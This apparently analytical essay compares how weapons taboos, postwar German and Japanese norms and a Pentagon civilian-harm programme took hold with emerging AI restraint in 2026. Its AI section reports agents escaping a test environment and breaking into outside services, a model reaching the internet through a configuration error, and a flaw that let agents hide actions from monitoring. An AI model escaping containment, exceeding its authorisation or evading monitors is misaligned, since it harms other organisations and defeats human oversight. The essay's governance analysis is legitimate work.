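On the first day of Britain's war with Germany, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, apparently by mistake. Hitler tightened the restrictions on submarine attacks for a while, but the navy wanted them lifted and soon got most of what it asked for. In December 1943, German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas killed dozens of people, and the Allies hid what had happened rather than blame Germany.

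The theory explains a good deal, but the same events have other explanations. Submarines could have starved Britain into surrender, so Germany had far more to gain from breaking the rule on submarine warfare than from using gas. Fear of retaliation is also enough to explain the secrecy at Bari, because the Allies didn't want Germany to think they were about to use gas. Germany's bombing of Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in 1940 doesn't fit easily with the idea that its air force was the more restrained one.

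The American navy's training and doctrine also gave way almost at once when the gain from breaking a rule was large enough. Before the war, the navy had trained its submariners mainly to attack warships and taught them that sinking merchant ships without warning was illegal. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

Legro's finding is more convincing as a warning about treaties. In 1936 the German government accepted detailed rules for submarines while its navy was building a submarine force and developing plans to attack shipping. Nobody had made the navy plan for a war in which it obeyed those rules, so it would have had to improvise to follow them.

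### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

After years of civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Defense Department adopted a plan in August 2022 to reduce the harm its operations did to civilians. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, and it went through nearly every step in the table at the start of this section. An evaluation by the department's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), describes the results in detail.

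Congress had already required the department to have a policy on civilian casualties, and it now also required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The department issued an instruction in December 2023 and revised eight of its main doctrinal publications the next summer, including those on targeting and planning. The army restarted a school for "red teams", groups that look for mistakes in a planned strike. Staff at regional commands studied who lived and worked near possible targets. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four.

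Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, considered civilian protection work "woke". He asked the commands to choose between cutting the staff by 65%, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026), nine commands chose the smallest cut and two rejected all three options. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, warned that cuts would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target and make American operations less efficient.

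The commanders may have stressed efficiency because they expected Hegseth to dismiss a moral argument. One of the reporters who saw the poll told NPR that the commanders had also cited a moral interest in protecting civilians. Their case failed, and in March officials told staff that the offices would close, Ismay and Khan reported at the time in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*.

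As of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a formal decision, but the programme shrank without one. By March 2025 one command had given up most of its staff and duties in this area, and another didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that was due to start work that October. According to The Intercept (2026), the programme went from just under 200 people to about two dozen, and the centre that Congress had required went from 40 to nine in 2025. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that required the centre. That law is still in force, so the centre still exists, but the inspector general found that it lacked tools it needed to do its job.

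The programme had law, doctrine, training and money, but offered very few careers. The plan called for official skill codes and career tracks, but these were not going to be ready by the end of September 2025. At least 14 parts of the department had also struggled to hire and train qualified people. Most of the specialists were therefore recent arrivals who, unlike the directors of Japan's Legislation Bureau, had no established profession to defend them. There was also no obvious plaintiff to sue the department for understaffing an office.

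On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Early reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. Checking that kind of information was part of the specialists' job, so the cuts may have contributed, but no public evidence establishes that they did. The department says it still considers civilian protection at every stage of planning.

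The strike and pressure from Congress gave the commanders another chance. In April 2026 the department's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed a programme with 70 full-time staff and placing the centre under the Joint Staff. Most commands had picked this staffing level, about 35% of the original, a year earlier. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reported on 31 August that Hegseth had not yet approved the proposal. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the United States has also stayed away from a meeting at NATO headquarters of an international group on civilian harm, which it founded with the Netherlands in 2023.

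This case is strong evidence that one government can dismantle an institution in months, even against the advice of its own generals and without repealing a single law. It does not show that the American armed forces have given up the older rule against deliberately attacking civilians, which has its own manuals, lawyers and courts-martial. The programme was only two and a half years old when the cuts began. An institution supported by a generation of officers might have resisted better, though the Legislation Bureau was also long established and still yielded.

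Because the law stayed on the books, the inspector general had a standard to measure the department against, and a future secretary could rebuild the centre without new legislation. But when the inspector general recommended a plan to ensure that the department obeyed the law, the policy chief's office did not agree that one was needed. Congress could set minimum staffing and funding levels, which would make quiet neglect harder, but it would have to notice when posts stayed empty and be willing to act.

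## How long internalization takes and what generational turnover contributes

The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme may have been easy to cut partly because it was new. The historical cases don't support any single figure for how long a rule takes to become established. A common answer is about a generation, which gives the people who remember life without the rule time to retire or die. But opinion surveys from postwar Germany suggest that many people changed their views, or at least their answers, well within their own lifetimes.

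### From first rule to costly test

In the table, the numbers in brackets count the years since the first rule, and an asterisk marks a date that depends on judgement.

| Case | First rule | Broad formal acceptance | Institutionalization | First costly test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German disarmament | 1919 | 1920 (1)* | Never | None; open breach in 1935 (16) |
| Article 9 in Japan | 1947 | 1960 (13)* | 1976 (29)* | 1991 (44)* |
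| West Germany's nuclear renunciation | 1954 | 1975 (21) | 1990 (36)* | 2022 onwards (68)* |
| Ban on using chemical weapons | 1899 | 1925 (26)* | 1997 (98)* | 1945 (46)* |
| American non-use of nuclear weapons | 1945* | Never | 1946 (1)* | 1950–53 (5–8)* |
| American ban on torture | 1984* | 1994 (10) | 1994 (10)* | None; broken from 2002 (18) |
| Landmine ban in the five countries that left | 1997 | 2003–12 (6–15) | After joining | None; exits from 2025 (28) |
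| Limits on recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1975 (1)* | 1976 (2) | None before the rules eased in 1978 |

Japan's dates are the most debatable. In 1960 Ikeda put constitutional revision aside, but his party never gave up the aim. The test came in 1991 with the Gulf War, when Japan helped pay for the American-led campaign but sent no troops to fight. Machida (2025), in *“Peace” or National Interest?*, describes the harsh foreign criticism that followed. Japan kept its rule during the war, then loosened it in 1992 by allowing peacekeeping missions.

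Germany's nuclear restraint has been under test since Russia invaded Ukraine, and the test isn't over. Germany had already failed an earlier test in 1956, when Adenauer began looking to France for a bomb. The chemical weapons ban also failed a test, in 1915, before it passed a later one. That later test came 46 years after the 1899 Hague declaration and 20 years after the Geneva Protocol, so the count depends on which rule is used as the start. American nuclear restraint didn't begin with a rule, so its count starts from Truman's order to stop atomic bombing.

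The steps didn't come in a fixed order either. The United States declined to gas Japanese troops half a century before there were inspectors and criminal laws against chemical weapons. The biologists, by contrast, had working guidelines within two years and never had to make a large sacrifice to follow them.

In the last column, the failures came after 16, 18 and 28 years, and most of the passes came after more than 40. This pattern alone doesn't show that rules get stronger with age, because a rule can only pass a test at 44 years if nothing destroyed it earlier, so the older rules are partly a selection of survivors. The timing of a test also depends on wars and rivals. Japan's 44 years reflect how long other countries left it in peace as much as how quickly the Japanese accepted Article 9.

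### Replacement and conversion

Public support for a rule can grow through cohort replacement, as older people who reject the rule die and younger people who accept it take their place, or through conversion, as people who rejected it change their minds. Simple arithmetic can show the limit on how fast replacement raises support.

Suppose that 30% of existing adults accept a rule, that 80% of people reaching adulthood accept it, and that the adult population turns over evenly in 60 years. If nobody ever changes their mind, the percentage who accept the rule after t years is

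30 + (80 − 30) × t/60

At this rate, acceptance reaches 50% after 24 years, which is a long time for a rule about a fast-moving technology. If only 60% of new adults accepted the rule, reaching 50% would take 40 years.

The same arithmetic limits how fast turnover alone can change opinion in real cases. If opinion moves faster than it would if every new adult held the new view, some older people must have changed their answers.

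West German polls allow several such checks. Conradt (1981), in *Cultura política, legitimidad, participación*, uses the Allensbach polling institute's surveys on the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution. Landschaftsverband Rheinland's *Coming to Terms with the Past* reproduces Allensbach polls about Jews and Hitler. Dalton's *Changing Political Cultures* traces the decline in the number of people who thought Bismarck had done the most for Germany. Ostrow describes a question that EMNID, another institute, asked repeatedly about whether Germans belonged among the western peoples.

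| Answer | Period | At the start | Furthest replacement could move it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Basic Law is good (all adults) | 1955–72 | 30% | 50% | 52% |
| The Basic Law is good (Protestants) | 1955–72 | 18% | 41% | 53% |
| Germany is better off without Jews | 1952–63 | 37% | 31% | 18% |
| Bismarck did the most for Germany | 1951–64 | 35% | 27% | 18% |
| We belong completely among western peoples | 1951–54 | 8% | 13% | 23% |

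Opinion changed by more than the ceiling in every row, though in the top row the difference is small enough to be sampling error. The calculation assumes that the people who died had average views. If they had all held the old view, replacement could account for the changes on Bismarck and on the Basic Law among all adults, and for nearly all of the change on Jews. It still could not account for the change among Protestants or the EMNID result.

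Protestants are a good example of conversion because Conradt offers a possible explanation for their change of mind. Many Protestants had suspected that Adenauer's mostly Catholic party had built a Catholic state in the west and cared little about recovering the largely Protestant east. By 1972 they had lived under the Basic Law for more than twenty years, and they approved of it exactly as often as Catholics did. Approval among women also rose, from 19% to 45%. In a 1978 survey with different wording, 71% of all adults supported the Basic Law.

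But most of the new supporters of the Basic Law had probably never opposed it, so "conversion" may be too strong a word for much of this change. In 1955 only 5% of West Germans disliked the Basic Law, while 51% said they knew nothing about it. Learning to like a constitution is easier than giving up a conviction, so people would presumably take longer to accept a rule they actively resent, as Germans resented Versailles.

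Allensbach also asked when in the twentieth century things had gone best for Germany. In 1951 almost half of respondents named the years from 1933 to 1939, according to History Today's *Good Times, Bad Times*. By the 1960s, Dalton reports, people overwhelmingly named the Federal Republic. Generational replacement would have changed only about a quarter of the adult population in fifteen years, so it can't explain this shift either. But the question is mostly about living standards. Someone who enjoyed full employment under Hitler and then bought a car under Adenauer could change his answer without changing his view of dictatorship.

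### What people say and what they think

Some Germans may have learned to hide their admiration for Hitler from pollsters without giving it up. Between May 1959 and June 1961, the share who thought he would have been one of the greatest statesmen of the time but for the war fell from 41% to 30%. But the share who disagreed rose only from 42% to 43%, while "don't know" rose from 17% to 26%. That last increase could reflect either doubt or more caution about answering.

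A norm can still benefit when people are merely careful about what they say. A person who hides his admiration for Hitler is less likely to pass it on, and he knows his neighbours would disapprove. In the first section's inequality, D has risen for him even if M has not.

Conradt finds something similar in attitudes to democracy. He suspects that many West Germans who said they favoured party competition in 1955 did so because it was the accepted answer. Only 37% of those who favoured it also thought well of the constitution that guaranteed it, a share that rose to almost 60% by 1972. In 1964 more than 70% called parliament necessary, but only 42% expected their own member to pay any attention to their problems. Conradt thinks public behaviour matched these professed values only from the late 1960s, when students became politically active, power changed hands and many more people joined in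 election campaigns and citizens' groups.

### How far adults change

The German record seems to conflict with research on individuals. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey studied Americans who had answered the same questions three times over four years. On most subjects, people's answers fluctuated around a stable level, and lasting changes were uncommon. If adults everywhere are like this, norms should spread mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

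There are two ways to reconcile the findings. First, West Germans had lived through defeat, occupation and a strong recovery, while the Americans in the panels had experienced nothing comparable. Second, slow change is hard to detect in a short panel. Approval of the Basic Law rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year, which over a four-year study would amount to about five points amid considerable random variation.

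Early experience can have a lasting effect. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in surveys from 1996 and 2006 that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. They attribute this largely to Nazi schooling, which was most effective in places where antisemitism was already common before the First World War.

Early polls loosely fit this. In August 1947 the under-30s were the group most likely to call National Socialism a good idea badly carried out. JTA's *Poll in Germany Shows Large Proportion of Youth Believes in Nazism* reports a later poll in which 55% of West Germans aged 30 to 44 said Hitler would have been Germany's greatest man had there been no war, compared with 42% of those aged 18 to 29. People schooled under Hitler may have kept their sympathy as they grew older, but the polls asked different questions,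 so this is only suggestive. Still, 42% of the youngest adults agreed, so we can't assume that young adults in a postwar society share the values of its constitution.

The division of Germany is a cleaner comparison, because the border between the occupation zones, rather than people's preferences, largely determined who lived under communism. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) used a large household panel that asked East and West Germans in 1997 and 2002 who should provide for families, the old, the sick and others in need. Answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces". East Germans wanted more from the state, even after allowing for their economic circumstances, and the effect was strongest among older people, who had lived under communism longer.

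Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations. About a third of the convergence came from generational turnover and two thirds from individuals changing their preferences. The estimate extends a straight line from two surveys five years apart, which is little evidence for a forecast. Fuchs-Schündeln later added answers from 2017 and found that convergence had continued but slowed.

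East Germans also trusted other people less than West Germans did, but that gap closed slowly or not at all. The difference between East and West on whether a wife should put her husband's career before her own more than tripled in the fifteen years after reunification. So living under the same institutions doesn't make people agree on everything, and an estimate based on attitudes to the welfare state may not apply to attitudes towards weapons.

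### How parents and schools pass a rule on

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier have a model of how views pass from one generation to the next. Let q be the share of parents who accept a rule. Each of them passes this view directly to a child with probability a, and parents who reject the rule pass on their rejection with probability b. A child who takes neither view from home copies a randomly chosen member of the parents' generation. The share in the next generation is then

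q + q(1 − q)(a − b)

If both kinds of parent are equally persuasive, a − b is zero and nothing changes. Suppose instead that 30% of parents accept the rule, a is 0.6 and b is 0.2. The share rises to 38% after one generation, 48% after two and 58% after three. Supporters of the rule therefore need three generations, or most of a century, to become a majority, even though they are much more persuasive as parents.

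The earlier example assumed that 80% of new adults would accept a rule that only 30% of their elders did. Families alone could not produce that difference. Schools, broadcasters or some shared experience would have to push most young people the same way. In the full model, parents also choose how much effort to put into passing on their views, and those in a minority try harder because their children are more likely to pick up the majority's view outside the home. A minority view can therefore last for a very long time.

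Peace education has been an important part of the curriculum in Japan's schools, and students there show a strong awareness of peace as a value. But Machida gives reason to doubt that this protects any particular limit on the armed forces. Abe had promoted the 2015 security laws as a "proactive contribution to peace". In an online survey experiment, Machida described the laws to some respondents as a contribution to peace and to others as serving the national interest. The peace description made people more willing to support using force, and the other had no clear effect. Schools can teach children to value peace without settling whether peace requires a country to keep its forces at home or to help its allies.

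### Whether turnover can undo a rule

If people accept a rule because they remember a catastrophe, support for the rule should fall as they die. Some evidence supports this worry. Kotschy and Sunde (2022), in *Does Demography Determine Democratic Attitudes?*, find that support for democracy in Western countries rises with age but is lower in more recent birth cohorts. But surveys from 1982 to 2018 show no decline in support for democracy or its basic principles in western or eastern Germany.

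Japan has already been through nearly complete generational turnover, since someone who was 18 when the war ended would be about 99 now. A large majority still wants to keep the renunciation of war. The ban on armed forces has much less support, but fading memory can't explain why governments started working around it, because they began in 1950, when almost every voter remembered the war well.

Timo Graf, who works on the annual survey by the German armed forces' research centre, told Urbancik in *Turning point* that in 2025 younger Germans were usually five or six points less favourable than older ones to the armed forces and to higher defence spending, though majorities of them supported both. Graf says young people have always been slightly less supportive. If so, the cause may be their age rather than their generation, since earlier sceptics must have become more supportive as they grew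 older. He also notes that many young Germans had little contact with soldiers after conscription ended in 2011.

Nuclear weapons are a possible exception. In the poll that Rombach cites, 44% of Germans aged 18 to 24 wanted a national bomb. If all adults eventually shared that age group's views, opposition would fall from 72% to at most 56%. That would seriously weaken the norm, but generational replacement alone would take about sixty years to have that effect. This is also only one poll, and young people may grow more cautious about the bomb as they age.

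### What sets the pace

Shocks can change opinion far faster than generational turnover can. In May 1958, 46% of West Germans thought courts should punish people for antisemitic activities. In January 1960, weeks after vandals painted swastikas on the synagogue in Cologne, 78% did. German support for higher defence spending jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine and reached 65% in 2025, the highest since the survey first included the question in 1996. Agreement that the United States was a reliable partner fell by 28 points in one year.

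But shocks may not change deeper attitudes. Graf told Urbancik that before 2022, more than 60% of Germans already considered both military and civilian means legitimate, about 20% rejected military force, and around 6% could be called militarists. The war in Ukraine barely changed those proportions. This is close to what Kiley and Vaisey would predict. People changed their minds about what the situation required but kept their general view of when force is acceptable.

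Turnover among leaders also takes effect faster than turnover in the population. *Generations and policy change* connects changes in Germany's economic policy with the departure of leaders who had lived through the Depression, the collapse of democracy and total war. Their successors had grown up with affluence and stability. The study covers the state's role in the economy, so it doesn't prove the same about military restraint, but a decision to build a bomb or use gas depends on even fewer people. An election can replace many of these people in a day, as Japan's did in February 2026.

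Prosperity seems to matter most at the beginning. Conradt describes West Germans' support for their political system in the mid-1950s as a judgement that it worked, and researchers who surveyed the country in 1959 doubted that this support would survive a serious crisis. By the mid-1960s support was high even among people who had gained little from the boom, and much of the increase in support had come from poorer and less educated groups. When left-wing terrorists attacked the state in the 1970s, its democratic institutions survived, although the government barred people with "anti-constitutional" views from public jobs.

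West Germany had about twenty fairly calm years before that crisis. Some of the countries that left the mine ban had nearly as long between joining and the invasion of Ukraine, but they still gave it up almost as soon as it seemed dangerous to keep. One difference is that West Germans voted, sued and argued under the Basic Law every year, and found that it served them. In Poland and Lithuania, hardly anyone had to do anything to keep the mine ban after the armies had destroyed their mines. Calm years probably strengthen a rule only if people use the rule during them.

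## Restraint on dangerous AI among states, firms and researchers so far

The oldest safety promises by frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, date from 2023, and the first laws aimed at those models took effect in 2025 and 2026. Nobody can yet tell whether these rules would survive without enforcement, because enforcement has only just begun. But the events of 2026 offer some evidence on the other three tests from the first section, which concern temptation, conviction and concealment.

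### What the developers promised

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits.

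The companies set those limits themselves, judged whether they had reached them, and could rewrite their policies. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how the company updates the framework and approves changes.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic made the change openly, much as Poland did when it left the mine ban. The simplest reading is that Anthropic had supported an unconditional pause only while the disadvantages seemed bearable.

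A kinder reading is that Anthropic still accepts restraint, but as a self-enforcing arrangement that each company keeps as long as the others do, because a company that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. Many members of the Geneva Protocol took the same position on poison gas. But the new condition excuses every company in a close race, since the companies behind have no lead and the company in front has only a small one.

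### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their controlled environment and broke into five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said it also slowed down because of early evidence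 that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

The company says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When that system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. An engineer can follow this procedure without holding any particular view on the dangers of AI.

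The interruption was short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 3 September it began releasing Astra, which it had already formally classed as Critical, though the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Later that month a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This time it resumed after 11 days, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents attack its research environments, and some found ways to reach the open internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and barred internet access.

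METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, also examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

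Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

### Conviction or damage control

These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, so they are better evidence than anything in its framework. But self-interest explains them about as well as conviction does. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and those companies could sue. Customers also don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

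Investigators may have added to the pressure. In late September an official confirmed to Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have known of it when the company first paused, but there is no public evidence that they did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also describes increased scrutiny of all the leading developers that summer.

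Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during tests, said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI therefore lost less ground by pausing that month than it would have if its closest rival had carried on as usual.

Stronger evidence of conviction would be a company stopping for months while a rival caught up, or internal papers showing that managers rejected a profitable training run as wrong. OpenAI's August post contains nothing like that. In it, OpenAI treats more capable models as something to build once monitoring and security are good enough. In August and September, the company followed a rule of repairing its safeguards before going on, which is much narrower than a rule against building dangerous models.

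OpenAI has been fairly open about the accidents, telling more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But developers also advertise each more powerful model they release, expecting it to impress customers and investors. Russia, by contrast, denies using chloropicrin because it expects other countries to object.

### Letters, resignations and dismissals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, signed the statement. Most signatories gave up nothing by signing, because they were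 not building frontier models.

Staff at the frontier AI developers signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed it, and guessed that this was about 8 to 10% of all staff at those developers (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Her guess implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If she was right, about nine in ten did not sign. They may have disagreed with the letter, feared for their jobs or disliked petitions.

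According to Wang, the signatories of the AI letter asked the American government to pace AI development. The biologists who wrote the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments and also stopped their own. The AI letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want an enforcer, but weaker evidence that they share a standard for what a researcher may work on. Mikita Balesni, another safety researcher, said while working at OpenAI that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. He presumably thought he could do more to lower that risk from inside the company.

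Researchers give up more by resigning than by signing a statement. An Anthropic researcher who gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading resigned partly because of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. They may well have meant it, but none of them promised to slow down alone.

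Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for people to keep control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yann LeCun, a well-known AI scientist, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, which gives researchers who share his view less reason to hold back work on them.

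About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it still intends to bring in outside evaluators.

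OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other staff from raising objections, as Komatsu's appointment probably did at Japan's Cabinet Legislation Bureau.

### Binding laws and a voluntary accord

Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. New York's rules take effect in January 2027, and Illinois has turned to outside audits. The European Union's penalties are larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

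These laws make some of the old pledges enforceable, at least on paper. California can punish a company for ignoring its own framework, but the company still writes that framework, decides how strict it is, and may remove a promise if it publishes and explains the change. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect.

American federal policy relies on AI companies' goodwill. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but it has no legal force. Three days earlier Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China, in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation",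 VOA reports. But he said afterwards that he and President Xi Jinping wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

Given these statements from the president, a company that ignores the accord has little reason to expect punishment from Washington. Some members of Congress want much stricter limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but this remains a proposal.

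### Human control of weapons

The United States and China have gone furthest on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. These promises required little change because humans already make that decision. States may still be tempted to automate it, since a machine could retaliate after an enemy had killed a country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, although by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker.

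In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). It isn't clear whether officials held a separate session that month.

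Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two descriptions don't match, because the second leaves room for autonomy in minor actions. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

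Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions. He fears that unless someone defines which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendation. An officer could then approve every strike simply by accepting what the machine recommends.

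Both countries could start by writing the understanding into their own law and doctrine. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility in American warfare, but Congress has not passed them. Pete Hegseth, whose title is now secretary of war, announced in September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command.

Governments have also spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that not all such weapons use AI and that many military drones are not autonomous. The ordinary laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, already apply to autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument specific to these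 weapons.

The proposal then went to a review conference in Geneva of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

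They have two years to do it, and experts will recommend whether the result should be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The article also reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

The 163 states make up more than four fifths of the UN's members, far above Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold. They could leave the consensus forum and write their own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997, but several of the countries most able to build these weapons would probably not join.

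### How far each rule has come

| Rule | Stage in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Enforced duty in California | Companies write and amend their own |
| Pause to repair failed safeguards | Pledge, with two short pauses at OpenAI | Self-interest also explains the pauses |
| Pause whatever competitors do | Pledge that Anthropic has withdrawn | The cost of falling behind |
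| Let outside evaluators in | Pledge by Anthropic and OpenAI | The company controls access |
| Build no superintelligence until it is safe | Proposal | No leading developer has agreed to stop |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use | Pledge, close to habit | No agreed way to check |
| Keep humans involved in other major military decisions | Spoken pledge | Nothing in writing |
| Accept binding limits on autonomous weapons | Proposal | Major military powers object |

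Human control of nuclear use is the closest to habit, because armed forces organised themselves around it long before anyone worried about AI. Among the newer rules, pausing after a failure probably has the best chance of becoming routine, since OpenAI now has procedures for it and good commercial reasons to avoid another break-in. That would make accidents less likely, but it would do much less to stop a company from training a more dangerous model once the company believed its safeguards worked.

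## Obstacles to internalizing AI restraint compared with weapons taboos

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that states and companies have delayed, abandoned or never built surprisingly many technologies that many people thought inevitable. Maas has listed about 160 candidates, many of which still need study. Some may have worked badly or cost too much, so avoiding them would not have required a norm. Gas and nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint because governments wanted them and could build them.

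*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say the two technologies are too different. Hatz replies that studying the differences is itself useful because it helps identify which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Several of these differences also affect how easily people could come to accept a rule.

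| Feature | Gas and nuclear weapons | The most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Firing a gas shell or exploding a bomb | Training a model or giving it certain abilities |
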